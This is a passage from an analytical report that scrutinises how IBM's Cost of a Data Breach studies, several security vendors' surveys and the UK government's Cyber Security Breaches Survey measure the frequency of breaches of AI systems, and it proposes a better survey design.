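| Loss of data integrity | 29% | 23 |
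| Financial loss | 23% | 18 |
| Reputational damage | 17% | 13 |

IBM probably got its 60% figure by adding the two effects that concern data, since they total 60% and none of the individual effects does. If so, it double-counted any organisation that reported both, and the true share with at least one of them could be from 31% to 60%. The total also mixes two kinds of harm, since data loses its integrity when someone alters or corrupts it, which can happen without anyone reading it.

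Only 31% of organisations with an AI breach reported unauthorised access, partly because IBM's definition of a breach requires only a potential risk. Some of the organisations may also have lost their records at another point in an attack that affected the AI system.

Percentages of such a small group are also imprecise. Even if the 78 organisations had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 31% would be about ten percentage points either way. IBM rules out margins of error because Ponemon didn't sample at random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

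### The organisations that were unsure

Another 8% of the 2025 sample, about 48 organisations, didn't know whether their breach had involved an AI incident. The share of the sample that had one is therefore between 13%, if none of these organisations did, and 21%, if all of them did. If they had AI incidents at the same rate as the organisations that did know, the share is 13 / 92, or about 14%.

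The range from 13% to 21% accounts only for the uncertainty that respondents reported. An organisation that answered "no" may have overlooked an AI incident. A "yes" can also be wrong: someone at Bee Cheng Hiang, for example, might well report its mailing error as an AI breach because AI wrote the faulty code.

The 2026 figure of 21% equals the top of the 2025 range. Better recognition of AI breaches could explain the whole increase in reports only if all 48 organisations that were unsure in 2025 had had one, which is hard to believe. The 2026 figure is also only the bottom of that year's range, which would reach 29% if 8% were unsure again.

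Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. Two random samples of this size would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance, and these differed by eight. But that calculation doesn't account for any differences in how Ponemon recruited the two groups or what it asked them.

The figures for shadow AI rose even faster. In 2025, 20% of the sample reported a security incident involving shadow AI and 11% were unsure. Even if everyone who was unsure had had one, the total would have been 31%, well below the 43% reported in 2026. The wording of the question might account for the increase, because Ponemon asked in 2025 whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI", while IBM's press statement referred to a breach. When the claims handler pasted a customer list into a free chatbot, that would arguably count as an incident. As more employers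 learn to look for this behaviour, more will answer yes even if employees behave no differently.

About half of the 2026 shadow AI incidents (49%) caused data loss or compromise, according to Emerging Europe, or roughly 21% of the sample. The same share had a breach of an AI model or application, but IBM treats shadow AI incidents and these breaches as separate categories, and an organisation could belong to both. Depending on the overlap, between 43% and 64% of the 2026 sample had at least one of the two. A figure for "AI security incidents" based on the same interviews could therefore be 21% or up to three times as high, depending on which incidents it counts.

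### Missing access controls

In 2025, 97% of the organisations with an AI breach (about 76 of the 78) lacked proper AI access controls. In 2026 the share was 92% (about 116 of 126), according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Emerging Europe explains that these controls include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and role-based access, which limits employees to what their jobs require.

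A figure for victims is hard to interpret without one for everyone else. The 2026 study supplies something close to it, because only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the share *x* of the other organisations that had controls follows from

0.40 = (0.21 × 0.08) + (0.79 × *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 0.49.

About 92% of the organisations that had an AI breach lacked the controls, compared with about 51% of those that had no AI breach. About 32% of the organisations without the controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

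That is still a large gap. Access controls very likely make some difference, given that DeepSeek's log database had no password, but the gap probably overstates how much they help.

Hindsight is one reason. A security chief who is asked after a breach whether the firm's access controls were "proper" knows that someone got in, and may well answer no about controls that seemed adequate a year earlier. If the controls had no effect, 51% of the 126 victims (about 64) would really have lacked them. For the figure to reach 92%, 52 of the other 62 would have to say their controls weren't proper when they were. That many is unlikely, but even half as many would shrink the gap considerably.

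The two questions may also differ, because "proper" controls are a higher standard than controls of some kind. A firm with a single shared password for its chatbot could truthfully say that it has controls but not proper ones. However, some of the organisations without an AI breach may have no AI systems to control, and leaving them out would lower the 51% and widen the gap.

Organisations that lack AI access controls may also have introduced AI quickly, connected it to more of their data, or neglected security in general. Any of these could lead to a breach, and Ponemon doesn't separate their effects. Its sample also leaves out organisations whose controls prevented every breach, so it can't show how much good controls reduce the risk overall.

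A firm's own access controls don't prevent every kind of AI breach. Stronger logins at Notion would not have stopped the intruders who took its chats from Fireworks. They also would not stop an email with hidden instructions from misleading an assistant that a properly logged-in employee was using.

IBM's wording often goes further than this evidence. In its 2025 press statement, IBM gives the 97% figure and then introduces the share of incidents that compromised data with the words "As a result". It also says that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached", which nobody can establish by studying only organisations that had a breach. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as blaming "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication". Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to data, goes further by stating in the subtitle of *AI Governance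 Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) that the study "proves" that governance failure is driving costs.

The 2025 report gives little support for a link between AI security incidents and the cost of a breach. Breaches that involved an incident on an AI model or application cost $4.46 million on average, almost the same as the $4.44 million average for all breaches.

### Reported causes

Ponemon also asked the organisations with an AI breach what kind of attack it was. They could choose more than one answer, but the 2025 percentages add up to only 107%, so most organisations probably chose just one.

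| Type of incident, 2025 | Share of the 78 | Organisations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion (inputs designed to make a model misjudge) | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 15% | 12 |

The figure for model inversion, in which someone reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, is hard to believe. It would mean that about 19 of the 600 organisations sampled noticed such an attack in a single year. None of the well-documented cases from DeepSeek to Fireworks involved one. To notice one, someone would have to read ordinary-looking chat logs and recognise training data in the answers. Few of these organisations can have been watching for that, since nearly all of them lacked even proper access controls.

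Respondents more likely used the label for something else, though such attacks may be more common than the public record suggests. For example, if the insurer's chatbot showed a trainee the directors' contracts, a head of operations might find nothing on the list about search permissions and choose the item that mentions getting sensitive data out of a model.

The list also had no entry for a badly configured cloud service, such as an open storage bucket, until 2026. That year, cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads came joint first at 27%, level with compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins. Each share corresponds to about 34 of the 126 organisations. The new category makes it hard to compare causes between the two years, and it might even have affected the headline figure. Some organisations with an open bucket of training data may not have thought of it as an AI incident until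 the study listed it as one. If all 34 would have answered "no" a year earlier, and none had any other AI incident, removing them would leave 92 organisations, or 15% of the sample, barely above the 13% of 2025. The real effect, if there was one, was surely smaller.

IBM concludes from the 2026 results that the causes were often structural. In a passage that Kiteworks quotes, the report says the results indicate "governance failures — not model risk". The first claim is reasonable, because between 27% and 54% of the organisations reported at least one of the two leading causes, depending on how many reported both. The second is too strong. Attacks on models were among the other types of incident, and two of them had the highest average costs in IBM's figures, at $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection. These averages rest on few cases. No more than 27% of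 the organisations reported any one type of incident, so at most about 34 reported model inversion, and several of those may have meant something else by the term.

Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, writes that attackers got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service at about one in five affected companies. That share is too low, because IBM gives 27% for misconfigured cloud services alone. The number may have come from a different finding, that roughly one in five organisations had an AI breach.

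### When the comparison group changes

IBM's best-known trend for 2026 is its reported rise in AI-enabled attacks. According to the press statement, one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, "a 56% increase over last year". That matches a rise from 16% in 2025 to 25%, but the two percentages may not have the same denominator. IBM described the 16% as a share of all breaches, including those due to human error and IT failures, while the 25% is a share of malicious breaches only.

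Malicious attacks made up 55% of the breaches in the *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026). Of these attacks, 25% were AI-enabled, which is about 14% of all breaches (0.25 × 0.55). Taken literally, IBM's figures show a slight fall from 16% of all breaches in 2025. However, IBM may have described the 2025 figure loosely, and the 16% may have been a share of malicious breaches only. Malicious breaches were 51% of the total that year, so the AI-enabled share of all breaches would then have risen from about 8% to 14%. The published wording favours the first reading, but the second is more plausible because attackers' use of AI has grown so much.

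The figures on security spending have a similar problem. In its statement, IBM contrasts the 85% of organisations that planned to spend more after learning about the most advanced AI models with the 64% that planned to do so after their breach. The 64% comes from the full sample of 602 organisations, while the 85% comes from a May 2026 follow-up that 456 of them answered, and covers only the 356 or so that knew about the new models. People who follow AI news closely may have been more willing to increase spending to begin with.

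The cost of AI incidents seems to involve yet another group. Joos reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average in 2026, compared with $4.70 million for the rest. If "involving AI" meant the 21% with a breached model or application, the overall average would be

0.21 × 5.33 + 0.79 × 4.70 ≈ $4.83 million.

IBM's overall average would be $4.99 million only if about 46% of the breaches were in the more expensive group, so that group probably includes shadow AI (43%) or attacks in which the attacker used AI. Kiteworks nevertheless attributes the $5.33 million figure to the organisations that lacked access controls, all of which were in the smaller group.

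Both IBM's reports and the press coverage of them contain errors. The 2025 report states that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policies, but a few pages later it states that 87% have no "governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". Emerging Europe found that the 2026 report puts the cost of model inversion 18% above the global average, although IBM's published figures imply about 22%. Security Management gives $6 million as the average cost of any breach, when that is roughly the average for AI-enabled breaches. These errors don't discredit the interviews, but it is worth checking any figure against the charts before quoting it.

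### Limits, interests and uses

IBM discloses most of the study's weaknesses. Ponemon used its judgement to choose which organisations to approach, and IBM believes this favoured those with more mature privacy or security programmes. These organisations may prevent more AI breaches than average, but they may also have more AI systems and notice more of their breaches, so the direction of the error is unclear. Ponemon didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. Outsiders can't check answers against public breach notices because Ponemon doesn't collect the organisations' names.

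The study also misses breaches nobody has found. In 2025, half of the organisations discovered their breach themselves, 31% learned of it from a well-meaning outsider and 19% heard from the attacker. Slow discovery is a particular problem near the end of each study period. Organisations in the 2025 edition took an average of 181 days to identify a breach. At that pace, a breach that began in mid-January 2026 would have been found in mid-July, about two weeks before IBM published its results.

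IBM also sells identity management, encryption and automated security software, the kinds of products that the study associates with cheaper breaches. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) follows the main findings with advice on securing AI agents' identities and data, and IBM's own article about the study ends with links to Guardium, its data security product. This gives no reason to think that Ponemon altered any answers. IBM's influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions and headline results. IBM can sell access controls to organisations that lack them, whereas choosing not to connect a chatbot to confidential files costs nothing and requires no product. IBM didn't exaggerate everything, though, and its 2025 report described AI incidents as "limited—for now".

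The study still provides information that incident databases and scans lack. It covers breaches that never became public and collects several accounts of each from people who dealt with it. It distinguishes between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI and incidents with shadow AI, and in 2025 it published the share of respondents who didn't know. It also discloses more about its methods than most surveys do, which is partly why readers can find so many faults in it.

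The study's main AI figure, 21%, is most useful to an organisation that has just discovered a breach. If the insurer's security team found an intruder, the figure would be a good reason to check the model server, the vector store and the chat logs in the first few hours, even if the first clue was a stolen laptop. An insurer that has had no breach can't use the figure as its own risk, because Ponemon studied only breached organisations.

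## Surveys of security staff and the UK government's survey

IBM studied only organisations that had had a breach. A survey that also includes other organisations could show what share of all organisations have had a breach through their AI systems. Companies that sell security products or advice have run several such surveys, and most of their headline figures fall between 74% and 89.5%. The UK government's survey has a much better sample but no question about breaches of AI systems. Its results still put an upper limit on how common such breaches can be among businesses in general.

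### What each sponsor counted

HiddenLayer (2024), which sells tools for protecting AI models, reported that 77% of companies had "identified breaches to their AI in the past year". Kroll (2026), a risk advisory firm, found that 76% had a security incident involving AI, but over two years. The highest figure, 89.5%, comes from *The State of AI 2026* (2026) by AvePoint, which sells software for governing data and AI agents. Kiteworks also ran a survey, and Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds of the organisations using AI had an AI-related incident. Gigamon, the network monitoring company whose survey the OECD's monitor logged as an incident, reported that AI was "involved" in 83% of breaches. TechNode Global (2026) gives 84% for Singapore.

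| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 edition | 150 IT security and data science leaders | Companies that "identified breaches to their AI" | Past year | 77% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 edition | 250 IT leaders | Organisations "definitely knowing" they had an AI breach | 2024 | 74% |
| Kroll | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at firms with revenue of $50 million or more | Security incidents involving AI applications or models | Past two years | 76% |
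| AvePoint | 750 respondents | At least one breach related to generative AI | Past 12 months | 89.5% |
| Kiteworks | More than 450 security, compliance, risk and IT staff | AI-related incidents, among the 64% that had deployed AI | Past 12 months | Almost two-thirds |
| Gigamon | More than 1,000 security and IT leaders | Breaches in which AI was "involved" | Past 12 months | 83% |

The announcements of these results omit the exact questions, the full lists of possible answers and how the sponsors found their respondents. But they do show that the sponsors counted different things.

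AvePoint seems to count an organisation if it had any of a list of problems with generative AI. The most common was an assistant producing inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content (40.1%), and others included insecure code from a coding assistant (33.6%) and harmful or concerning advice (30.5%). If the insurer's chatbot misquoted the claims manual once and had no other problems all year, the insurer would probably be among the 89.5%. Only two of the problems clearly involve a break-in: a prompt injection that got past an assistant's safeguards (39.6%) and unauthorised access to generative AI tools (4.1%). Between 39.6% and 43.7% of organisations had at least one of these, depending on how many had both. Some of the prompt injections may just have been employees testing what the assistant would refuse to do.

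AvePoint also uses "breached" in more than one sense. It reports that 72% of organisations that were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised access were breached anyway, as were 62% of those that were "extremely confident". These two groups made up 82.6% of the sample. Even if every other organisation had a breach, the overall rate could be no higher than

(0.826 × 0.72) + (0.174 × 1) ≈ 77%,

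which is well short of 89.5%. The 62% and 72% must therefore come from a narrower question, probably about unauthorised access.

Kroll's two-year period makes its 76% hard to compare with annual figures. If the same firms had incidents in both years, the annual rate would also be 76%. If no firm had incidents in both years, it would average 38%. If the risk *r* was the same each year and an incident in one year made no difference to the next, then

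1 − (1 − *r*)² = 0.76, which gives *r* ≈ 0.51.

In Kroll's survey, 54% of firms with very high cyber maturity reported an AI incident, compared with 89% of those with very low maturity. This is better evidence about risk than IBM's comparison of access controls, because Kroll included firms that had no incident. But the other 46% of the very mature firms reported no incidents, so none were recorded as unsure. Kroll may not have offered "unsure" as an answer, or may have left out the people who chose it.

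The Kiteworks figure covers only organisations that had deployed AI. It equals roughly 42% of everyone surveyed (0.64 × 0.65). Smart Industry also reports that 74% of respondents had a general security incident and 80% had an incident of either kind. About 6% therefore had only an AI incident, while about 36% had both. Some of the 36% may have counted one event twice, such as a stolen password that opened both the office network and the chatbot.

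Gigamon's 83% figure mainly concerns attackers' use of AI. Its survey's closest measure of AI system breaches is the 33% who reported direct attacks on language model systems, though some of those attacks may have failed. If the 33% is a share of the organisations that had a breach (65% of the sample), it equals about 21% of all respondents.

Two other surveys cast doubt on the highest rates. Netskope (2026) reports that 39% of respondents had an AI "near-miss", 51% had none and 10% didn't know. Near misses should be more common than breaches, yet HiddenLayer, Kroll and AvePoint all report breaches or incidents at about twice that rate. In a 2025 survey covered in Data Centre Solutions' *AI's fast-moving ecosystem is top GenAI-related security risk*, only 14% of enterprises reported a data breach of any kind in the previous 12 months. That could be consistent with HiddenLayer's 74% only if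 most of HiddenLayer's "AI breaches" exposed no data or the two samples were very different.

### HiddenLayer's changing figures

HiddenLayer's press release for its 2025 edition has the headline "AI Breaches on the Rise", based on an increase to 74% from "67% reporting the same last year". But the figure HiddenLayer had published the year before was 77%, which would make 74% a fall.

Both figures could come from the same answers. If the first survey offered a scale, 67% might have chosen "definitely" and another 10% something like "probably". HiddenLayer would then have counted both groups in 2024 but only the first in 2025. Either method would be reasonable if used consistently. The rise from 67% to 74% could also be due to chance, because two random samples of 150 and 250 people could easily differ by nine percentage points.

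The 2026 edition's figures on shadow AI have a similar problem. HiddenLayer (2026) reports that 76% of organisations considered shadow AI a definite or probable problem, "up from 61% in 2025". The 61% matches the figure published in 2024, while the 2025 release gave 72%. Compared with the 2025 release, the increase was four percentage points, not 15.

The number of people who took part in 2026 is also unclear. The press release gives 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) advertises research from "500+ security professionals". HiddenLayer doesn't explain the difference. It may have added the previous edition's 250 respondents, or included people it consulted in some other way. The figure of 250 is safer to use with the survey's percentages, because the release links it directly to the survey.

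The 2026 release gives no overall breach rate, although that was the main finding in both earlier years. It reports that 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had an AI breach in the past 12 months, almost four times the 8% who were unsure in IBM's 2025 study. So at most 69% can have reported a breach, compared with 74% the previous year. The drop might reflect fewer breaches, a new question or greater honesty about what security staff can detect.

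The reported causes also raise doubts. In the 2025 edition, 45% identified breaches from malware in models downloaded from public repositories. If that means 45% of the organisations that had a breach, about a third of the whole sample was breached this way in a single year. None of the well-documented cases, from DeepSeek to Fireworks, is known to have started with a malicious model file. Security chiefs may well have reported a breach when a scanner had blocked such a file. HiddenLayer sells a scanner of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

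### Breaches that staff kept quiet

In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding breach reports for fear of backlash. In the previous edition, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach out of concern for their reputation.

The 53% could be a share of all respondents or only of those whose organisations had a breach. If it is a share of all respondents and refers to AI breaches in the past year, more than three-quarters of the organisations that knew of a breach must have kept one quiet (53 out of at most 69). If it is a share of those with a breach, it is at most 37% of the sample. HiddenLayer's release also doesn't identify whom the respondents failed to tell, which matters because hiding a breach from a regulator may be illegal, while not telling journalists about a minor one is normal.

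Respondents can consistently support mandatory disclosure, as 85% do, without disclosing breaches voluntarily, though HiddenLayer sees "hypocrisy" in this. A company that discloses a breach voluntarily may lose customers to competitors that stay silent, and a law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage.

ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds* (2025) describes a survey by the security company VikingCloud in which 48% of cybersecurity leaders admitted withholding information about material breaches from their boards, and 22% admitted concealing five or more incidents. These admissions support using anonymous surveys, because people evidently disclose things in them that they hide elsewhere. But someone with a serious breach to hide may still decline to take part.

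### The UK government's sample and questions

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Home Office commission an annual survey from the research company Ipsos. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, along with charities and educational institutions.

Ipsos drew the businesses at random from a commercial database. It called each one until it got an interview, a refusal or a reason to exclude the business, and made at least seven calls before giving up. It asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. It deliberately interviewed a disproportionate number of large firms, then weighted the answers so that each size, sector and region counted in proportion to its share of UK businesses. The results represent about 1.4 million businesses with employees. They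 don't cover sole traders, most public bodies or businesses with no computers or online presence.

The survey's results could be biased even though businesses were selected at random, because few of them took part. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview, or 13% after an adjustment for unusable and ineligible records. DSIT acknowledges that organisations with more serious incidents may be less willing to take part, although it has no direct evidence of this.

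Ipsos read out a list of events and asked whether the business had experienced any of them in the previous year, including any that did no harm. The list covers ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks, hacking of bank accounts, impersonation, phishing, unauthorised access by staff or outsiders, eavesdropping on calls or messages, account takeovers and "any other types". A business could answer yes even if its only event was a phishing email that an employee deleted.

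No item on the list mentions AI. If a thief copied the insurer's vector store, the insurer's security chief would probably report unauthorised access by outsiders, and nobody could tell from the results that an AI system was involved. If the thief took the insurer's chats from a supplier, as happened to Notion's customers, the security chief might think no item applied.

The latest edition did add two questions about AI, one on adoption and one on security. 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, compared with 45% of those with at least 250 employees. Among businesses that used AI or were considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks.

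An earlier government survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), asked businesses which kinds of AI they used and how they protected it. Interviewers called 10,924 businesses to find 350 that used AI or planned to. Of the current users, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI. DSIT didn't weight the answers and warned that they don't represent UK businesses as a whole.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed the annual survey for the first time in March 2026. *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the results "clear and insightful" but criticises how DSIT explains their uncertainty. The regulator found that the main bulletin was too long and that the information on confidence intervals and on how well the sample represents businesses was too complex. It recommended that DSIT state margins of error plainly,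 show the size of each population next to its sample, and look for ways to shorten the bulletin. DSIT received the review only a month before publication and left most of the changes for the next edition.

The survey's margin of error is larger for smaller groups. For a result near 50%, it is about 2.6 percentage points either way for businesses overall, but at least seven or eight points for large businesses, because only 155 of them took part.

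### What the UK results rule out

In the UK survey, 43% of businesses identified at least one breach or attack, and 51% of those had experienced only phishing. The share that reported anything else was therefore

0.43 × (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.21, or about 21%.

A business that had an AI system breach and reported it as a cyber security breach should be among this 21%, along with every business that had a virus, an impersonation or a denial-of-service attack. Some respondents might have reported an emailed prompt injection as phishing, but even then the share with an AI breach could not exceed 43%. The rate for UK businesses at large therefore cannot be 74% or more, if "breach" means something the person in charge of security would recognise as one.

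The true share is probably far below 21%, because that figure includes failed attacks. Ipsos asked further questions to identify which events were crimes, excluding those that software had blocked and accidental unauthorised access. By that standard, 19% of businesses were victims of cyber crime, and only 3% of a crime other than phishing. Among businesses with any breach or attack, 2% reported that someone had altered, destroyed or taken personal data. That is about 0.9% of all businesses (0.43 × 0.02), including cases with no connection to AI.

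These results don't rule out a high rate among businesses that use AI. If 76% of the 21% that had adopted AI tools had an incident, they would make up about 16% of all businesses, which is less than the 21% that reported something besides phishing. AI users would then account for three-quarters of that group, which is unlikely but possible.

A high incident rate is more compatible with the UK results for large firms. Of these firms, 69% identified a breach or attack, and 47% reported impersonation, so at least 47% had something other than phishing. Since 45% of large firms had adopted AI, an incident rate of 76% among those adopters would amount to only 34% of all large firms (0.45 × 0.76). Kroll surveyed only firms with revenue of at least $50 million, so the UK results can't rule out its 76% figure for such firms.

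The UK government's survey makes it doubtful that many of the incidents reported by security staff were successful break-ins. Only 3% of large UK businesses reported that outsiders had accessed their files or networks without permission, and 7% reported some other type of breach or attack. Most of the incidents in Kroll's survey would have to fall into categories such as malware, or be events that UK respondents didn't consider cyber security breaches. The second explanation is even more likely for AvePoint's figure, since few people would report a chatbot's inaccurate answer to an interviewer who had asked about hacking and ransomware.

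### How wrong answers distort a rare event

Even a random sample can give the wrong rate if some respondents answer incorrectly. Two numbers describe how reliable the answers are. Sensitivity is the share of organisations with a breach that answer yes, and specificity is the share of organisations without one that answer no. If the true rate is *p*, then

reported rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

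Suppose 5% of 1,000 organisations had an AI system breach, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 90%.

| | Had a breach | Had no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Answer no | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The survey would report a rate of 12.5%, two and a half times the true one, and 95 of the 125 organisations that said yes (76%) would be wrong. This happens even though nine in ten organisations without a breach answered correctly, because they far outnumber the organisations that had one. Interviewing more organisations would not correct the error, since a sample of 100,000 would give the same 12.5% with a smaller margin of error.

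With the same error rates, the reported figure would be too high if the true rate were below 20% and too low if it were above. For instance, if half of all organisations had a breach, the reported figure would be 35%.

But occasional mistakes can't explain the highest vendor figures. If the true rate were 5%, about 77% of the organisations without a breach would have to answer yes to produce Kroll's 76%. So many security chiefs are unlikely to be wrong about whether they had a breach, but they could easily and correctly answer yes to a question about any incident involving AI.

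In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made a related criticism of estimates of money lost, in which a single answer can outweigh all the others. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss per person, or $10 billion when the average is applied to 200 million adults. An exaggerated loss is not naturally offset by other answers, because nobody can report a loss below zero. DSIT has stopped publishing average costs because a few very large losses made them unreliable.

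A yes-or-no question limits the effect of any one answer, but a similar imbalance remains when the event is rare, because far more organisations can wrongly say yes (950 in the example) than can wrongly say no (50).

Surveys miss breaches that nobody has noticed, and DSIT warns that its own survey may systematically underestimate the real level of breaches and attacks for this reason. This problem is particularly relevant to AI systems, because an intruder who reads a vector store that keeps no access records leaves little evidence. Undetected breaches lower the sensitivity in the formula. If only 20% of affected organisations noticed their breach and no unaffected organisation reported one, a true rate of 5% would appear as 1%.

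The two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out. With a true rate of 5% and a specificity of 90%, wrong yes answers alone would produce a reported rate of 9.5%, even if no affected organisation had detected its breach. Which error is larger depends on the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, and none of the sponsors has published estimates of sensitivity or specificity for AI breaches.

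### A better survey

The cheapest improvement would be to add a few questions to the UK survey, which already identifies the businesses that use AI. At 21% of 2,112, there would be about 440 of them, and probably more because Ipsos interviews extra large firms. If the measured rate were 5%, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 440) ≈ 0.02,

or two percentage points either way, and somewhat more after weighting. That would be precise enough to distinguish 5% from 20%, though not from 4%.

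Respondents should not have to decide what counts as an "AI breach". The interviewer could ask whether, in the last 12 months, anyone had without permission accessed or taken data from the organisation's training data, model files, model servers, document search, chat logs or the accounts its AI tools can use. The interviewer could then ask the same about suppliers. The affected Notion customers could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Inaccurate AI answers, employees' use of unapproved tools and attackers' use of AI would need their own questions so that analysts could count them separately.

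The answer options should distinguish a confirmed breach from a suspected one and include "don't know". The interviewer should also ask whether the organisation keeps records that would have revealed a breach, because a "no" without such records is little more informative than a "don't know". In a large firm, the head of security may not know about a chatbot that the marketing department bought. Sending the questions in advance would give respondents time to ask colleagues.

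Everyone who answers yes should describe what happened, how they found out and what data was involved. Trained coders could apply one definition to all the descriptions and exclude reports of blocked malware and misquoted manuals. Ipsos already asks similar follow-up questions about crime, and it listens to interview recordings when an answer about costs or the number of attacks looks implausible.

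Follow-up questions would correct wrong yes answers but would not reveal breaches that respondents missed. To estimate how many were missed, investigators would have to examine the systems of some organisations that said no. In the example, 20 of the 875 organisations that said no did have a breach, so a check of 200 would find only about four or five, even if the investigators missed nothing. Many organisations would also refuse the check, and those that agreed might have better security than the rest. The resulting estimate of the survey's sensitivity would be rough, but it would be based on some evidence rather than a guess.

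A security vendor could sponsor such a survey if it agreed in advance to publish the questionnaire, the response rate and the number of respondents who answered "don't know", whatever the results. The survey should also give the breach rate for AI users and for all organisations. For example, if 5% of AI users had a breach and 21% of businesses used AI, the rate for all businesses would be about 1%.
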